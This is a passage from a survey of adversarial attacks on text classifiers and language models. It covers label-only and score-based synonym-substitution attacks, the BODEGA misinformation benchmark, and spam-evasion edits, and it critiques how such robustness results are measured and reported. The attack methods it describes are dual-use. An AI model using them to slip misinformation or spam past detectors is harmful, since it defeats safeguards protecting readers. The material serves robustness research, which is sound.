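*LBA* shows how an attack can work without scores. It first swaps random words for synonyms until the label flips, then restores some of the original words. After that, it repeatedly picks one of the changed positions, proposes another synonym and estimates whether the new text is worth a query. The estimate combines the text's quality with the importance of the position:

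$$A_j = \frac{e^{f(j)}}{\sum_t e^{f(t)}}$$

Here $f(j)$ is the number of successful flips that included a change at position $j$. A position with five flips gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of a position with three. These counts replace the probability drops that TextFooler uses.

Hiding the scores gives a model little protection. With 50 queries per text, *LBA* and four other label-only attacks flipped BERT's answer on 91% of MR sentences, while TextFooler, which had the scores, flipped it on 14%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because TextFooler uses many of its 50 queries to rank the words and normally has stricter similarity rules. The label-only attacks also produce worse text with few queries. One of them, LeapAttack, changed 24% of the words, compared with 14% for *LBA* and 11% for TextFooler.

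The same tests included three language models. They used 500 texts from each dataset and allowed at most 50 queries per text on MR and 200 on Yelp. The shares of words changed are for *LBA*.

| Victim model | MR success | MR words changed | Yelp success | Yelp words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91% | 14% | 97% | 8% |
| LLaMA2-7b-chat | 90% | 15% | 63% | 13% |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | 97% | 11% | 75% | 10% |
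| "GPT-4o" | 72% | 20% | 51% | 22% |

On MR, the two open language models were no more robust than BERT. All three language models did better than BERT on Yelp, where the attack also had to change more words. But these success rates come from the random swaps that all the label-only attacks start with, so they measure how well a model withstands random synonyms. A more careful search might find flips that the random swaps missed.

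It is unclear what the third model was. The paper calls it GPT-4o but gives the version as "GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20", and "tts" is OpenAI's abbreviation for text-to-speech. The paper's label checks covered only texts that had fooled BERT. About a third of the MR sentences checked no longer fit their original label, and the share could be higher for the "GPT-4o" texts, which have more changed words.

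### Llama 3 under a score-based attack

Belde and colleagues attacked a Llama 3 model and five older models by replacing words with WordNet synonyms. The attack used class probabilities and could change any number of words. On IMDB, the ordinary greedy version flipped 98% of Llama 3's correct classifications, averaging 430 queries per success and changing 7% of the words. The success rate was similar against DistilBERT, at 99%, but only 70% against DeBERTa, which is much smaller than Llama 3.

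DeBERTa's advantage disappeared on Yelp, where the attack succeeded on 95% of reviews. T5, another older language model, showed the opposite pattern, with attack success rates of 99% on IMDB and 74% on Yelp. Such large differences between film and customer reviews make it hard to call any one model robust in general.

Llama 3, from 2024, is the newest open model named in these two studies. None of the studies described here ran fresh word-level attacks on the leading models of late 2026, so those models' robustness to these attacks remains unknown.

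### BODEGA: testing misinformation classifiers

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for classifiers that detect misinformation. It is built on OpenAttack and covers four tasks. The average lengths in the table come from *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*.

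| Task | What the classifier decides | Average words | Texts attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | Does the article come from a strongly biased source? | 314 | 400 |
| Propaganda | Does the sentence use a propaganda technique? | 22 | 416 |
| Fact checking | Does the evidence support or refute the claim? | 47 | 405 |
| Rumours | Does the Twitter thread start with a rumour? | 146 | 415 |

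Most benchmarks set a minimum similarity and count the successful attacks. BODEGA instead gives each altered text $x'$ a score that combines success and similarity:

$$\text{score}(x, x') = \text{confusion} \times \text{semantic} \times \text{character}$$

The confusion score is 1 if the model's answer changes and 0 otherwise. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a neural network that rates how close two sentences are in meaning. The character score is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text. BODEGA averages the result over all the texts, and a higher score means a more successful attack.

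In one example, BERT-Attack changed "Despite the hysteria of the left" to "Given the hysteria of the left" on its 26th attempt. The classifier had labelled the original sentence as propaganda with 95% confidence, but it labelled the altered one as not propaganda with 55% confidence. The loaded word "hysteria" is still there, so the original label still seems right.

Very different attacks can get the same average score. An attack that flips half the texts with a combined similarity of 0.8 scores 0.40, and so does one that flips 80% of them with a combined similarity of 0.5. The separate parts of the score are therefore worth reading alongside the average.

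BODEGA has two scenarios. In the *untargeted* scenario, any changed answer counts as a success, even if the original answer was wrong, so the confusion score isn't the standard attack success rate. In the *targeted* scenario, the attack alters only misinformation that the model has correctly detected and tries to get the model to label it credible. Neither scenario limits the number of queries.

### Were the larger models more vulnerable?

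Przybyła and colleagues tested eight attacks on four classifiers: an LSTM that reads the text in both directions (BiLSTM), BERT, and two sizes of Gemma, a language model that Google released in 2024. They fine-tuned BERT and both Gemma models, so the attacks could use class scores. The table gives the score of the most successful attack on each classifier in each scenario.

| Scenario | Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
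|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Hyperpartisan news | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Untargeted | Propaganda | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Untargeted | Fact checking | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Untargeted | Rumours | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Targeted | Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Targeted | Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Targeted | Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
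| Targeted | Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

They conclude that classifiers built on newer language models are usually more vulnerable than their predecessors, by up to 27%. This is the rise from 0.41 for BERT to 0.52 for Gemma 7B on targeted fact checking. But the conclusion is based mainly on the targeted scenario, where Gemma 7B was more vulnerable than BERT on three of the four tasks. In the untargeted scenario, Gemma 7B was less vulnerable on two tasks, more vulnerable on fact checking and about equal on rumours.

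The larger model looks even better when the attacks are considered separately. The next table shows how often each attack changed the answer in the untargeted scenario, first for BERT and then for Gemma 7B.

| Attack | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 92% → 51% | 77% → 62% | 70% → 63% | 41% → 36% |
| PWWS | 82% → 60% | 75% → 64% | 69% → 62% | 38% → 37% |
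| BERT-Attack | 96% → 75% | 70% → 67% | 77% → 85% | 44% → 52% |
| DeepWordBug | 29% → 18% | 36% → 12% | 53% → 6% | 23% → 12% |

Six of the eight attacks work at word level, and Gemma 7B changed its answer less often than BERT in 18 of the 24 comparisons they give across the four tasks. Five of the six exceptions came from BAE and BERT-Attack, which use BERT to propose replacement words. The largest improvement over BERT was against DeepWordBug's misspellings, perhaps because Gemma had seen far more misspelled text in training.

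In the targeted scenario, the same count is 12 out of 24. One likely reason is that a classifier can be biased towards one category. BERT-Attack flipped every rumour that Gemma 7B had correctly detected, but only 52% of all the texts in that task. The model's output is evidently much easier to change to "credible" than to "rumour". A classifier with this bias will do badly in the targeted scenario whatever its size.

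The training methods also differed. Przybyła and colleagues trained BERT in the ordinary way but trained Gemma with QLoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it stores the model at lower precision and trains only a small set of added weights. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) found that techniques specific to large language models did not markedly reduce robustness, so QLoRA is probably not the main cause of the differences.

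### Size in a wider range of models

A comparison of four classifiers with three different designs can't separate the effect of size from the effect of design. Howe and colleagues' study isolates size better because it compares many sizes within two model families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples per task. Their attacks add 10 or 25 tokens to the end of a text instead of replacing words, so the results are only indirect evidence about synonym attacks.

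Larger Pythia models were often more robust. On IMDB, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference when the task was to identify the longer of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB but not on spam detection.

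Howe and colleagues also trained models on successful attacks. Larger models needed fewer of these examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation. Increasing a model's size may therefore help most when the developer also trains it to resist attacks.

### The 2024 shared task

A competition built on BODEGA revealed a weakness in the benchmark's semantic score that affects the comparison between BERT and Gemma. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition. Six teams attacked a BiLSTM, BERT and a RoBERTa model trained to resist attacks, on BODEGA's four tasks and a fifth about COVID-19 misinformation. None of the classifiers was a large language model.

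The organisers ranked the teams by average BODEGA score. For each team, people then compared 100 altered texts from successful attacks on RoBERTa in the fact-checking task with the originals. The third column gives the automatic semantic score for the same task and model.

| Team | Average BODEGA score | Semantic score, fact checking | Kept the meaning, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 0.75 | 0.82 | 11% |
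| TextTrojaners | 0.71 | 0.84 | 7% |
| TurQUaz | 0.49 | 0.75 | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.48 | 0.68 | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.38 | 0.78 | 96% |
| SINAI | 0.35 | 0.89 | 99% |

The two teams with the best BODEGA scores came last in the human check. TextTrojaners had a higher semantic score than MMU_NLP, but people accepted only 7% of its texts, compared with 96% of MMU_NLP's. SINAI replaced letters with lookalikes, which leaves the wording intact. OpenFact and TextTrojaners replaced whole words, and in a fact-checking task, changing one name or date can make a true claim false.

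This casts doubt on the finding that Gemma is more vulnerable than BERT on fact checking. In an example from the original BODEGA study, BERT-Attack changed "an American 1986 film" to "an American 1987 film" but left the date in the evidence as 1986. A good fact checker should change its answer, but BODEGA counts that as a successful attack made with a tiny edit. Gemma 7B was the more accurate fact checker, with an F-score (a measure that balances missed cases and false alarms) of 0.97, compared with 0.94 for BERT. Some of the extra successful attacks on Gemma may therefore be cases where it was right to change its answer. People would have to label the altered texts for both models to find out how many.

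The competition also shows the limits of training against one attack. The organisers had trained RoBERTa on texts from BERT-Attack. BERT-Attack changed BERT's answer on 70% of propaganda texts but RoBERTa's on only 32%. OpenFact changed BERT's answer on 97% of them and RoBERTa's on 93%.

### BeamAttack

The 2025 BeamAttack paper describes an attack that the TextTrojaners team developed by extending its entry. It uses RoBERTa to propose words for each position and a beam search to keep the most damaging combinations, and it can also delete words. For some tasks, it ranks the words with LIME, which tests hundreds of altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the results.

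The paper's abstract gives a success rate of over 99%, but the figure in its analysis is 97.16% (6,503 successes). The rate was lowest for BERT on rumours, at 80%. Some successful edits are absurd, such as changing "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" to "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". "Advertisement" appeared as a replacement 488 times, probably because the classifiers associate it with commercial content.

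The attack would also be a very expensive way to test a commercial language model. In the shared task, the team's entry averaged 15,458 queries per text against RoBERTa on rumours, which comes to about 6.4 million calls for all 415 threads.

### AdvGLUE++ and PromptRobust

Reusing stored adversarial texts avoids most of this cost. DecodingTrust, a 2023 evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, included a set of such texts called AdvGLUE++. They came from attacks on three open models derived from Meta's LLaMA (Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna) and were then given to the GPT models. This removes AdvGLUE's dependence on BERT and RoBERTa, but GPT-4's score still measures how well attacks on other models transfer to it.

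PromptRobust, also from 2023, alters the instruction instead of the text to be classified. It is useful to a developer whose users write their own prompts, but of little use to a company that fixes the prompt and lets strangers supply only the text, since the attacker can't change the instruction.

### Robustness, general ability or familiarity?

A newer model may do better on an old test because it is more robust, because it is better at the task in general, or because its training data included the test. The evidence shows some gains that general ability doesn't explain, but it can't rule out that the models saw the test during training.

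BERT and Gemma 7B classified hyperpartisan news almost equally well, with F-scores of 0.75 and 0.76, but TextFooler changed BERT's label on 92% of texts and Gemma's on 51%. Better accuracy can't explain that gap. Gemma may be more robust to synonyms, or it may just be more confident, which would hide the small changes in its scores that guide TextFooler's attack. Attacking a recalibrated copy of Gemma, as Raina and colleagues recommend, would help to tell which explanation is right.

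General ability doesn't guarantee robustness either. Howe and colleagues tested Pythia models on spam and found that the 6.7-billion-parameter model was easier to attack than a much smaller one, though every model was at least 98% accurate.

A model's familiarity with the test texts is harder to measure. Even new attacks start from MR, IMDB and Yelp texts that have been online for years, and a model that has memorized a review's rating may give the same answer after a few words change.

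Researchers can search Pythia's main training collection, the Pile, for test texts because it is public. Qwen2.5's developers have not released their training data. For models like Qwen2.5, a tester could collect reviews written after the training data ends, match them to the older test reviews in length and in the model's accuracy before the attack, and attack both sets with the same settings. If the attack succeeds much more often on the new reviews, familiarity with the older ones probably accounts for part of the model's apparent robustness on them.

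## What can results from one model and one dataset show?

Results from one model and one dataset can show that the model has a weakness, but they are a poor guide to how other models will do, or how the same model will do on other texts. Singh and colleagues tested their genetic attack, GAversary, on three models and two datasets, and its success rate ranged from 23% to 92%. Their abstract gives only the strongest of the six results.

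### One attack, six results

GAversary runs inside TextAttack and needs only the model's output scores. It starts by making altered copies of the text, each with up to five random replacements. To replace a word, it takes up to four words on either side and finds the entries in the counter-fitted embedding closest to that context. It keeps the one that moves the model's prediction furthest towards a wrong label. It then combines and edits the copies over several rounds, as other genetic attacks do.

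Singh and colleagues compared it with BAE and A2T, the fast gradient-based attack. The table shows accuracy under attack, with the success rate calculated from it in brackets.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Word CNN | 76.8% | 27.6% (64%) | 44.3% (42%) | 5.8% (92%) |
| MR | LSTM | 77.9% | 25.0% (68%) | 38.6% (50%) | 7.0% (91%) |
| MR | BERT | 84.2% | 36.5% (57%) | 59.8% (29%) | 19.5% (77%) |
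| AG News | Word CNN | 91.6% | 73.9% (19%) | 82.2% (10%) | 56.9% (38%) |
| AG News | LSTM | 91.6% | 73.5% (20%) | 77.5% (15%) | 62.1% (32%) |
| AG News | BERT | 95.1% | 81.6% (14%) | 82.9% (13%) | 73.2% (23%) |

In the abstract, GAversary lowers accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, which is the result for the word CNN on MR. BERT's accuracy on AG News falls from 95.1% to 73.2%. Singh and colleagues call the CNN result their best case and print all the others. But a reader who saw only that result would think GAversary makes classifiers almost useless, while one who saw only the BERT result would think BERT mostly withstands the attack.

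The gap between the two older attacks varies just as much. Against BERT on MR, BAE leaves accuracy 23 points lower than A2T does, and its success rate is nearly twice as high. On AG News the accuracy gap is only one point, so someone who tested only on that dataset would conclude that the two attacks are equally strong.

The ranking of the models also changes with the attack. On AG News, the word CNN looks more robust than the LSTM under A2T (82.2% against 77.5%), less robust under GAversary (56.9% against 62.1%) and about the same under BAE. BERT's advantage over the word CNN is 16 points under GAversary but less than one point under A2T. A researcher who used only A2T and AG News might reasonably conclude that BERT's extra size adds no robustness.

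The running times have the same problem. According to the abstract, GAversary takes around 5% longer than the other attacks. That is roughly true of BAE on BERT, where GAversary took 1,547 seconds and BAE took 1,484. But on the word CNN, GAversary took 66 seconds and BAE took 666.

The attacks rank in the same order in all six rows, with GAversary doing the most damage and A2T the least. This is decent evidence that the order would hold on a seventh, similar test, but not that GAversary's search is better.

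### What else differs between GAversary and its rivals

GAversary doesn't constrain part of speech or similarity in meaning, whereas TextAttack's BAE and A2T recipes constrain both. Looser constraints alone can raise a success rate by tens of percentage points, so the table can't show how much of GAversary's lead comes from the genetic search. Running GAversary with BAE's constraints would show this.

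The settings are also uncertain. The paper's text gives a population of 60 and reports no improvement after 20 generations, while the settings table gives a population of 20 and a maximum of 30 generations. Neither pair fits the reported number of queries well. Against BERT on AG News, GAversary failed on 77% of the texts it attacked. If each failure took 30 generations of 20 new texts, or 600 queries, the average over all attacked texts would be at least 460, but the paper reports 218. A population of 60 over 20 generations would double that minimum. The gap might exist because the library answered repeated texts from its cache, or because the average covers only successful attacks.

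### The dataset matters more for some attacks than for others

Morris and colleagues ran five attacks on TextAttack's own BERT models, and BAE was again weak on AG News. The table gives the attacks' success rates and the average text length, in words, for each dataset.

| Attack | SNLI (8) | MR (20) | AG News (43) | IMDB (215) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 78.4% | 61.5% | 16.9% | 55.6% |
| Faster genetic | 74.9% | 40.7% | 18.1% | 46.7% |
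| DeepWordBug | 99.0% | 78.2% | 60.7% | 80.9% |
| PSO | 91.8% | 92.7% | 79.4% | 100% |
| TextFooler | 96.3% | 88.7% | 79.5% | 100% |

AG News is the hardest dataset for all five attacks, but a tester who used only TextFooler would hardly notice, because TextFooler's success rate is only 1.2 times as high on SNLI as on AG News. BAE's is more than four times as high. In Jin and colleagues' original experiments, TextFooler flipped 87% of BERT's correct answers on both MR and AG News, so AG News looked no harder than MR.

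BAE's low success rate on AG News is one of the few results here that are similar across studies. Singh and colleagues measured 14%, and Morris and colleagues measured 17%. Those two studies may have used the same saved model, but Raina and colleagues trained their own DeBERTa models, whose accuracies imply a rate of 16%.

### Why is AG News harder to attack?

Text length doesn't explain the results in the table, because IMDB reviews are five times as long as AG News stories and much easier to attack. A longer text gives an attack more words to try, but it also gives the model more evidence for the right answer.

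Text length matters when the attack has a limited number of queries. Asthana and colleagues allowed 500 queries per text, and TextFooler succeeded on only 51% of IMDB reviews, compared with 94% of the short sentences in SST-2. Morris and colleagues mention no such limit, and in their tests IMDB was the easiest dataset for TextFooler to attack. So IMDB can rank as the most vulnerable dataset or one of the most robust, depending on the query limit.

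The dataset can also affect results through an attack's constraints, some of which depend on text length. A2T always allows four changed words, which is a fifth of an average MR sentence but only about a tenth of an AG News story, so it can change relatively less of the text on AG News. BAE's similarity check uses an option in TextAttack's code to skip texts of fewer than 15 words, so it misses many MR sentences but covers most news stories. That probably helps BAE on MR, but BAE also fools BERT on more than half of IMDB reviews, which the check does cover.

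The number of categories is a worse explanation. AG News has four and MR has two, but more categories should make an attack easier, since any wrong answer counts. Raina and colleagues also attacked DeBERTa on tweets labelled with six emotions, where BAE's success rate was 68%, about the same as the 65% on MR. SNLI has three categories and is the easiest dataset of all for BAE to attack.

A better explanation is that the topic of a news story depends on many words, while the sentiment of a film review depends on few. In a story about a football match, the team names, the score, the stadium and the word "season" all point to sport, so an attack has to change several of them. In a 20-word sentence about a film, one adjective may decide the label. The share of words that TextFooler changed fits this explanation. In Morris and colleagues' runs against BERT, it was 23.5% on AG News, 18.7% on MR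 and 7.2% on IMDB. The faster genetic attack can change at most 20% of the words, which rules out many of the edits that AG News requires. TextFooler and PSO have no such limit, and their success rates drop much less on AG News than the genetic attack's does.

BAE is probably less effective on news for another reason. BERT picks replacements that fit the surrounding words, so in a story about politics most replacements will also be about politics, and the topic stays the same. In a film review, they may reverse the sentiment, so some of BAE's successes on MR are likely to be texts whose true label has changed. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, BAE changed "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking" to "a short, naturally dramatic piece", which removes much of the praise.

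The model's *margin*, the gap between its score for the correct category and its highest score for any other, also differs from text to text. When the margin is small, a small change to the text can be enough to change the prediction. In an example from Singh and colleagues, GAversary changed BERT's prediction for a story headed "Congress Passes Bill Allowing Space Tours" by replacing only "Congress" with "Senate" and "final" with "ultimate". The story could plausibly count as science, business or world news, so the margin was probably small before the attack.

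High confidence can make a model look more robust than it is. In Raina and colleagues' tests, making DeBERTa overconfident raised its accuracy under TextFooler by 37 points on MR, 53 on AG News and 11 on the emotion tweets. A difference in robustness between two datasets can therefore partly reflect how confident the models are, so testers should recalibrate the models before comparing datasets.

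None of these studies separates the causes cleanly. A researcher could do so with fairly little work by altering AG News, for example by classifying only the headlines to shorten the texts, or by merging the four topics into two. If BAE's success rate stayed below 20% in both cases, neither text length nor the number of categories could be the main reason it is low.

### Differences between models, and between categories

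In Asthana and colleagues' results, attack success varied much less between models than between datasets. Across all their attacks and datasets, the attacks fooled XLNet 61% of the time, BERT 63% and RoBERTa 66%. BAE succeeded on 36% of IMDB reviews and 71% of Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news sites. All twelve attacks often succeeded on the same Civil Comments text, but more than three rarely succeeded on the same IMDB review.

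The three models are closely related, though, and success rates vary more across a wider choice of models. In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) used six attacks from OpenAttack on 20 classifiers from Hugging Face, a site where developers share trained models. The average success rate was 53%, but it ranged from 30% for the most robust model to 78% for the least. The choice of dataset made little difference, but all four datasets consisted of film or product reviews.

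That range is hard to interpret because many of the 20 models had nothing to do with reviews. One detects hate speech in tweets, another sorts company statements by environmental and social topic, and a third was fine-tuned for Japanese. A hate-speech detector has no correct label for a film review, so an "incorrect prediction" on one doesn't mean that hate speech could be altered to evade the detector. The results show that these models' outputs change easily on unfamiliar text, which is not the weakness their users would worry about.

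Qin and colleagues also examined ten pairs of models in which one was a further fine-tuned version of the other. Fine-tuning made the model easier to attack in all eight pairs that they class as BERT designs, and harder to attack in both pairs built on ELECTRA. They conclude that ELECTRA is particularly advantageous for security-conscious users. Two pairs are too few to support that conclusion, because any oddity of those four models would look like a property of ELECTRA. One pair detects signs of suicide risk and the other handles Malay and English, yet both were tested on English reviews.

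Even within one dataset, an attack can succeed much more often on some categories than on others, and a single success rate doesn't show this. Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on real and fake news articles and found that it could easily make a model call a real article fake, but the reverse was much harder. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) describes a similar imbalance on AG News. Its attack, which alters a numerical representation of the text and turns it back into words, easily got science stories classified as world news or business but rarely got world news classified as science or sport.

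An attack's overall success rate therefore depends on the mix of categories. Suppose an attack flips the classifier's label on 95% of real articles and 55% of fake ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its success rate is 75%. On a news feed where nine articles in ten are real, it is 91%. A forger who wants fake articles to pass as real cares only about the 55%. Asthana and colleagues allowed for this in their abuse datasets by attacking only the toxic comments, since few people want their harmless comments to look abusive.

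### How much could be chance?

A test on a sample of texts has a margin of error. If an attack flips a share $p$ of the $n$ texts it attacks, the 95% margin is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin is widest when $p$ is near 50%, where it is about 3 points with 1,000 texts, 10 with 100 and 22 with 20. The example commands on TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use* page attack 100 texts or 20. Samples this small are enough to check that the software works, but a user who copied the 20-text command and got a success rate of 50% would know only that the true rate was probably between 28% and 72%.

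The relevant $n$ is the number of texts attacked, which is smaller than the number sampled because the tools skip texts that the model already gets wrong. Morris and colleagues sampled 100 IMDB reviews. Their 55.6% success rate for BAE is what 50 successes in 90 attacks would give, and the margin of error would then be about 10 percentage points. So the table can't show whether BAE does better on MR, at 61.5%, than on IMDB, but it clearly shows that BAE's success rate on AG News differs from its rate on IMDB.

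Singh and colleagues don't state how many texts they attacked, but their accuracies imply the number. Every MR accuracy matches a whole number of correct answers out of 1,066, the full test set, and every AG News accuracy matches a whole number out of 7,600. The margins of error for the success rates are therefore about 3 points on MR and 1 point on AG News, so chance in the choice of texts can't explain the large gaps in their table.

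Their smallest gap is more interesting. On AG News, BAE flipped 1,033 of BERT's correct answers and A2T flipped 934. Both attacked the same texts, so the right comparison is a *paired* test, which ignores the texts where the two attacks had the same result. If BAE alone flipped $b$ texts and A2T alone flipped $c$, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would come up less than 5% of the time if the attacks were equally strong. Here $b - c$ is 1,033 − 934 = 99. The paper doesn't give $b$ and $c$ separately, but their sum can't exceed 1,033 + 934 = 1,967, which would mean that the attacks never flipped the same text. Even then, $z$ is 99/√1967, or 2.2. With more overlap it would be higher. BAE really is slightly better than A2T against this copy of BERT on texts like these, but a lead of 1.3 points is too small to matter to anyone choosing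 between them.

Pairing helps most when the sample is small. Suppose two attacks run on the same 100 texts, and one flips 60 and the other 50. If the results are treated as separate samples, the 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. But if the stronger attack flipped all 50 texts that the weaker one did and 10 more, then $b$ is 10, $c$ is 0 and $z$ is 3.2, which is strong evidence of a difference. This calculation requires each attack's result on each text.

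### Training the model again

Two models trained in the same way on the same data can differ because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. Testing on more texts doesn't reduce this variation. Singh and colleagues attacked one ready-made copy of each model, so their results can't show how much a second model trained the same way would have differed.

Results seem to vary little between runs of ordinary training. Raina and colleagues trained their standard DeBERTa model three times, and its accuracy on MR was 17.8% ± 0.5 under TextFooler and 31.4% ± 1.2 under BAE. *SCAT* (2023), which presents a method for training more robust classifiers, reports standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.4 points for BERT-Attack on AG News, also over three runs.

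Defences can be much less stable. Raina and colleagues tested one version of DDi-AT, a training method that makes models extremely confident, and measured an accuracy of 50.6% ± 21.2 under PWWS, although clean accuracy varied by only about one point. Someone who trained that model once could have reported 30% or 70% in good faith. After recalibration, accuracy was 28.1% ± 2.1, so most of the variation evidently came from how much each run's confidence disrupted the attack.

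Three runs also leave a wide margin of error on the average. If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, the 95% margin is about 2.5$s$ with three runs and 1.2$s$ with five. High-temperature training raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler by 8 points, but the standard deviation was 4.6 points, which gives a three-run margin of about 11 points, so that result alone could be luck. It is more believable because accuracy under TextFooler rose with all five training methods that Raina and colleagues combined with a high temperature.

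*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) reports five runs of a detector for AI-generated text, each tested on 53,738 samples. The average accuracy over the two categories was 92.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points between runs. If the categories are of similar size, the sampling error on that many texts is only about 0.1 points, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from training. The paper takes the small spread as a sign that the detector's robustness comes from its design and data rather than a lucky seed. The five runs make luck an unlikely explanation for the score, but they can't show which part of the design is responsible, because that requires runs with the part removed.

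A paired test on two saved models has the same limit. It can show that one model is more robust than the other. To show that one training method is better, a researcher has to train several models with each method and compare the averages.

### What one result does establish

GAversary changed the word CNN's answer on 757 of the 819 MR sentences that the CNN had classified correctly. Anyone with the saved model and the altered texts can check this. The changed answers count as mistakes only if readers still give the altered texts their original labels. If readers do so for even a fraction of the 757, the model has a real weakness, whatever the results on AG News.

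Results from one model and one dataset are enough for some purposes. A company that runs one classifier on one kind of text wants to know whether that classifier fails on that text, and an average over twenty other models wouldn't help. Such results are a poor basis for ranking attacks, models or training methods in general.

A failed attack establishes much less, as the spam experiment in *Evasion Attacks* illustrates. Parker Hummel, Ryne Skabo and Muhammad Abusaqer fine-tuned DistilBERT on a public collection of 5,574 text messages. It classified 98.75% of the 558 test messages correctly, including 66 of the 71 that were spam. They then made a fixed series of edits to a small set of the spam messages. In one message beginning "WINNER!! As a valued network customer", they replaced letters with digits ("netw0rk cust0mer"), then added extra spaces, and finally added the closing phrase "Thanks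 for your time." The model's spam probability usually stayed high, and none of the edits made the model accept a message it had caught.

One message behaved in the opposite way. The model missed it at first, giving it a spam probability near zero, but the digits raised that probability close to one. When the researchers added a cleaning step that undid such edits, the model missed the message again. One possible explanation, though only a guess from a single message, is that the model had learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of spam. If so, a defence that corrects the spelling removes useful evidence.

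Finding no successful edits is weak evidence of robustness, because the sample is tiny and the edits weren't chosen to fool the model. If the researchers edited five messages and the model had already misclassified one, only four could flip. Zero flips out of four is compatible with a true flip rate as high as 53%, because 0.47⁴ is about 5%. An attack like TextFooler tries dozens of replacements and keeps the most damaging, whereas these edits would have been the same for any classifier. The edits change spelling and spacing and add a phrase, so they don't test robustness to synonym substitution.

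Hummel and colleagues acknowledge the small dataset, the short list of edits and the lack of an automated search, and they don't claim that spam filters in general are safe. Their broader conclusion, that vulnerability depends strongly on whether the input is an image or a text, is less well supported. They base it on a comparison with an image classifier, whose accuracy fell from 98.6% to 0.4% under attack. But the image attacks used the model's gradients to find the worst possible change, while the text edits used no information from the model. This difference between the attacks could explain the whole contrast in results. Running TextFooler on the same DistilBERT model and 66 spam messages would be a fairer comparison, and it would take a few minutes.

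### What to report

A paper that tests robustness should give:

- the result for every combination of model and dataset, and a range in the abstract if there is no room for more. GAversary's success rate is 92% in one combination and 23% in another;
- results from at least two attacks with different sources of replacement words. TextFooler alone makes MR and AG News look almost equally vulnerable, and BAE alone makes them look completely different;
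- the number of texts attacked and the number flipped, for each category. Without these, a reader can't work out the margin of error or see that real news flips more easily than fake;
- the number of training runs and the spread between them, after recalibration. One version of DDi-AT varied by 21 points before it and 2 points after;
- the outcome for each text, so that others can run paired tests;
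- the settings as the program prints them. Copying them by hand is one way to end up with two different population sizes in the same paper.

Recent papers follow some of this. The table covers four that differ widely in scope.

| Paper | Models | Datasets | Attacks | Texts per dataset | Training runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1,066 and 7,600, judging by the scores | 1 |
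| *Evasion Attacks*, text experiment | 1 | 1 | fixed edits only | a handful | 1 |
| Qin and colleagues | 20 | 4 | 6 | 100 | 1 |
| Raina and colleagues | 3 | 3 in the main tests | 4 | about 1,000 or more | 3 |

Only Raina and colleagues combine several models, datasets and attacks with repeated training. Qin and colleagues tested far more models, but took their 100 texts per dataset from the training sets, which some of the models may have learned from. Singh and colleagues test enough combinations to show the variation in their results, but they give no margins of error, random seeds or breakdown by category. They say their code is public, which could settle the question of the population size, but the paper's reference for it still has "URL TBC on publication" in place of an address.

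Hummel and colleagues trained and tested the text classifier with a single seed, although they repeated one of their image attacks from five random starting points and found that accuracy varied by less than 0.2 points. Four more runs of the text classifier would have been easy to add, because fine-tuning DistilBERT for one pass over 4,459 short messages takes minutes on an ordinary graphics processor.
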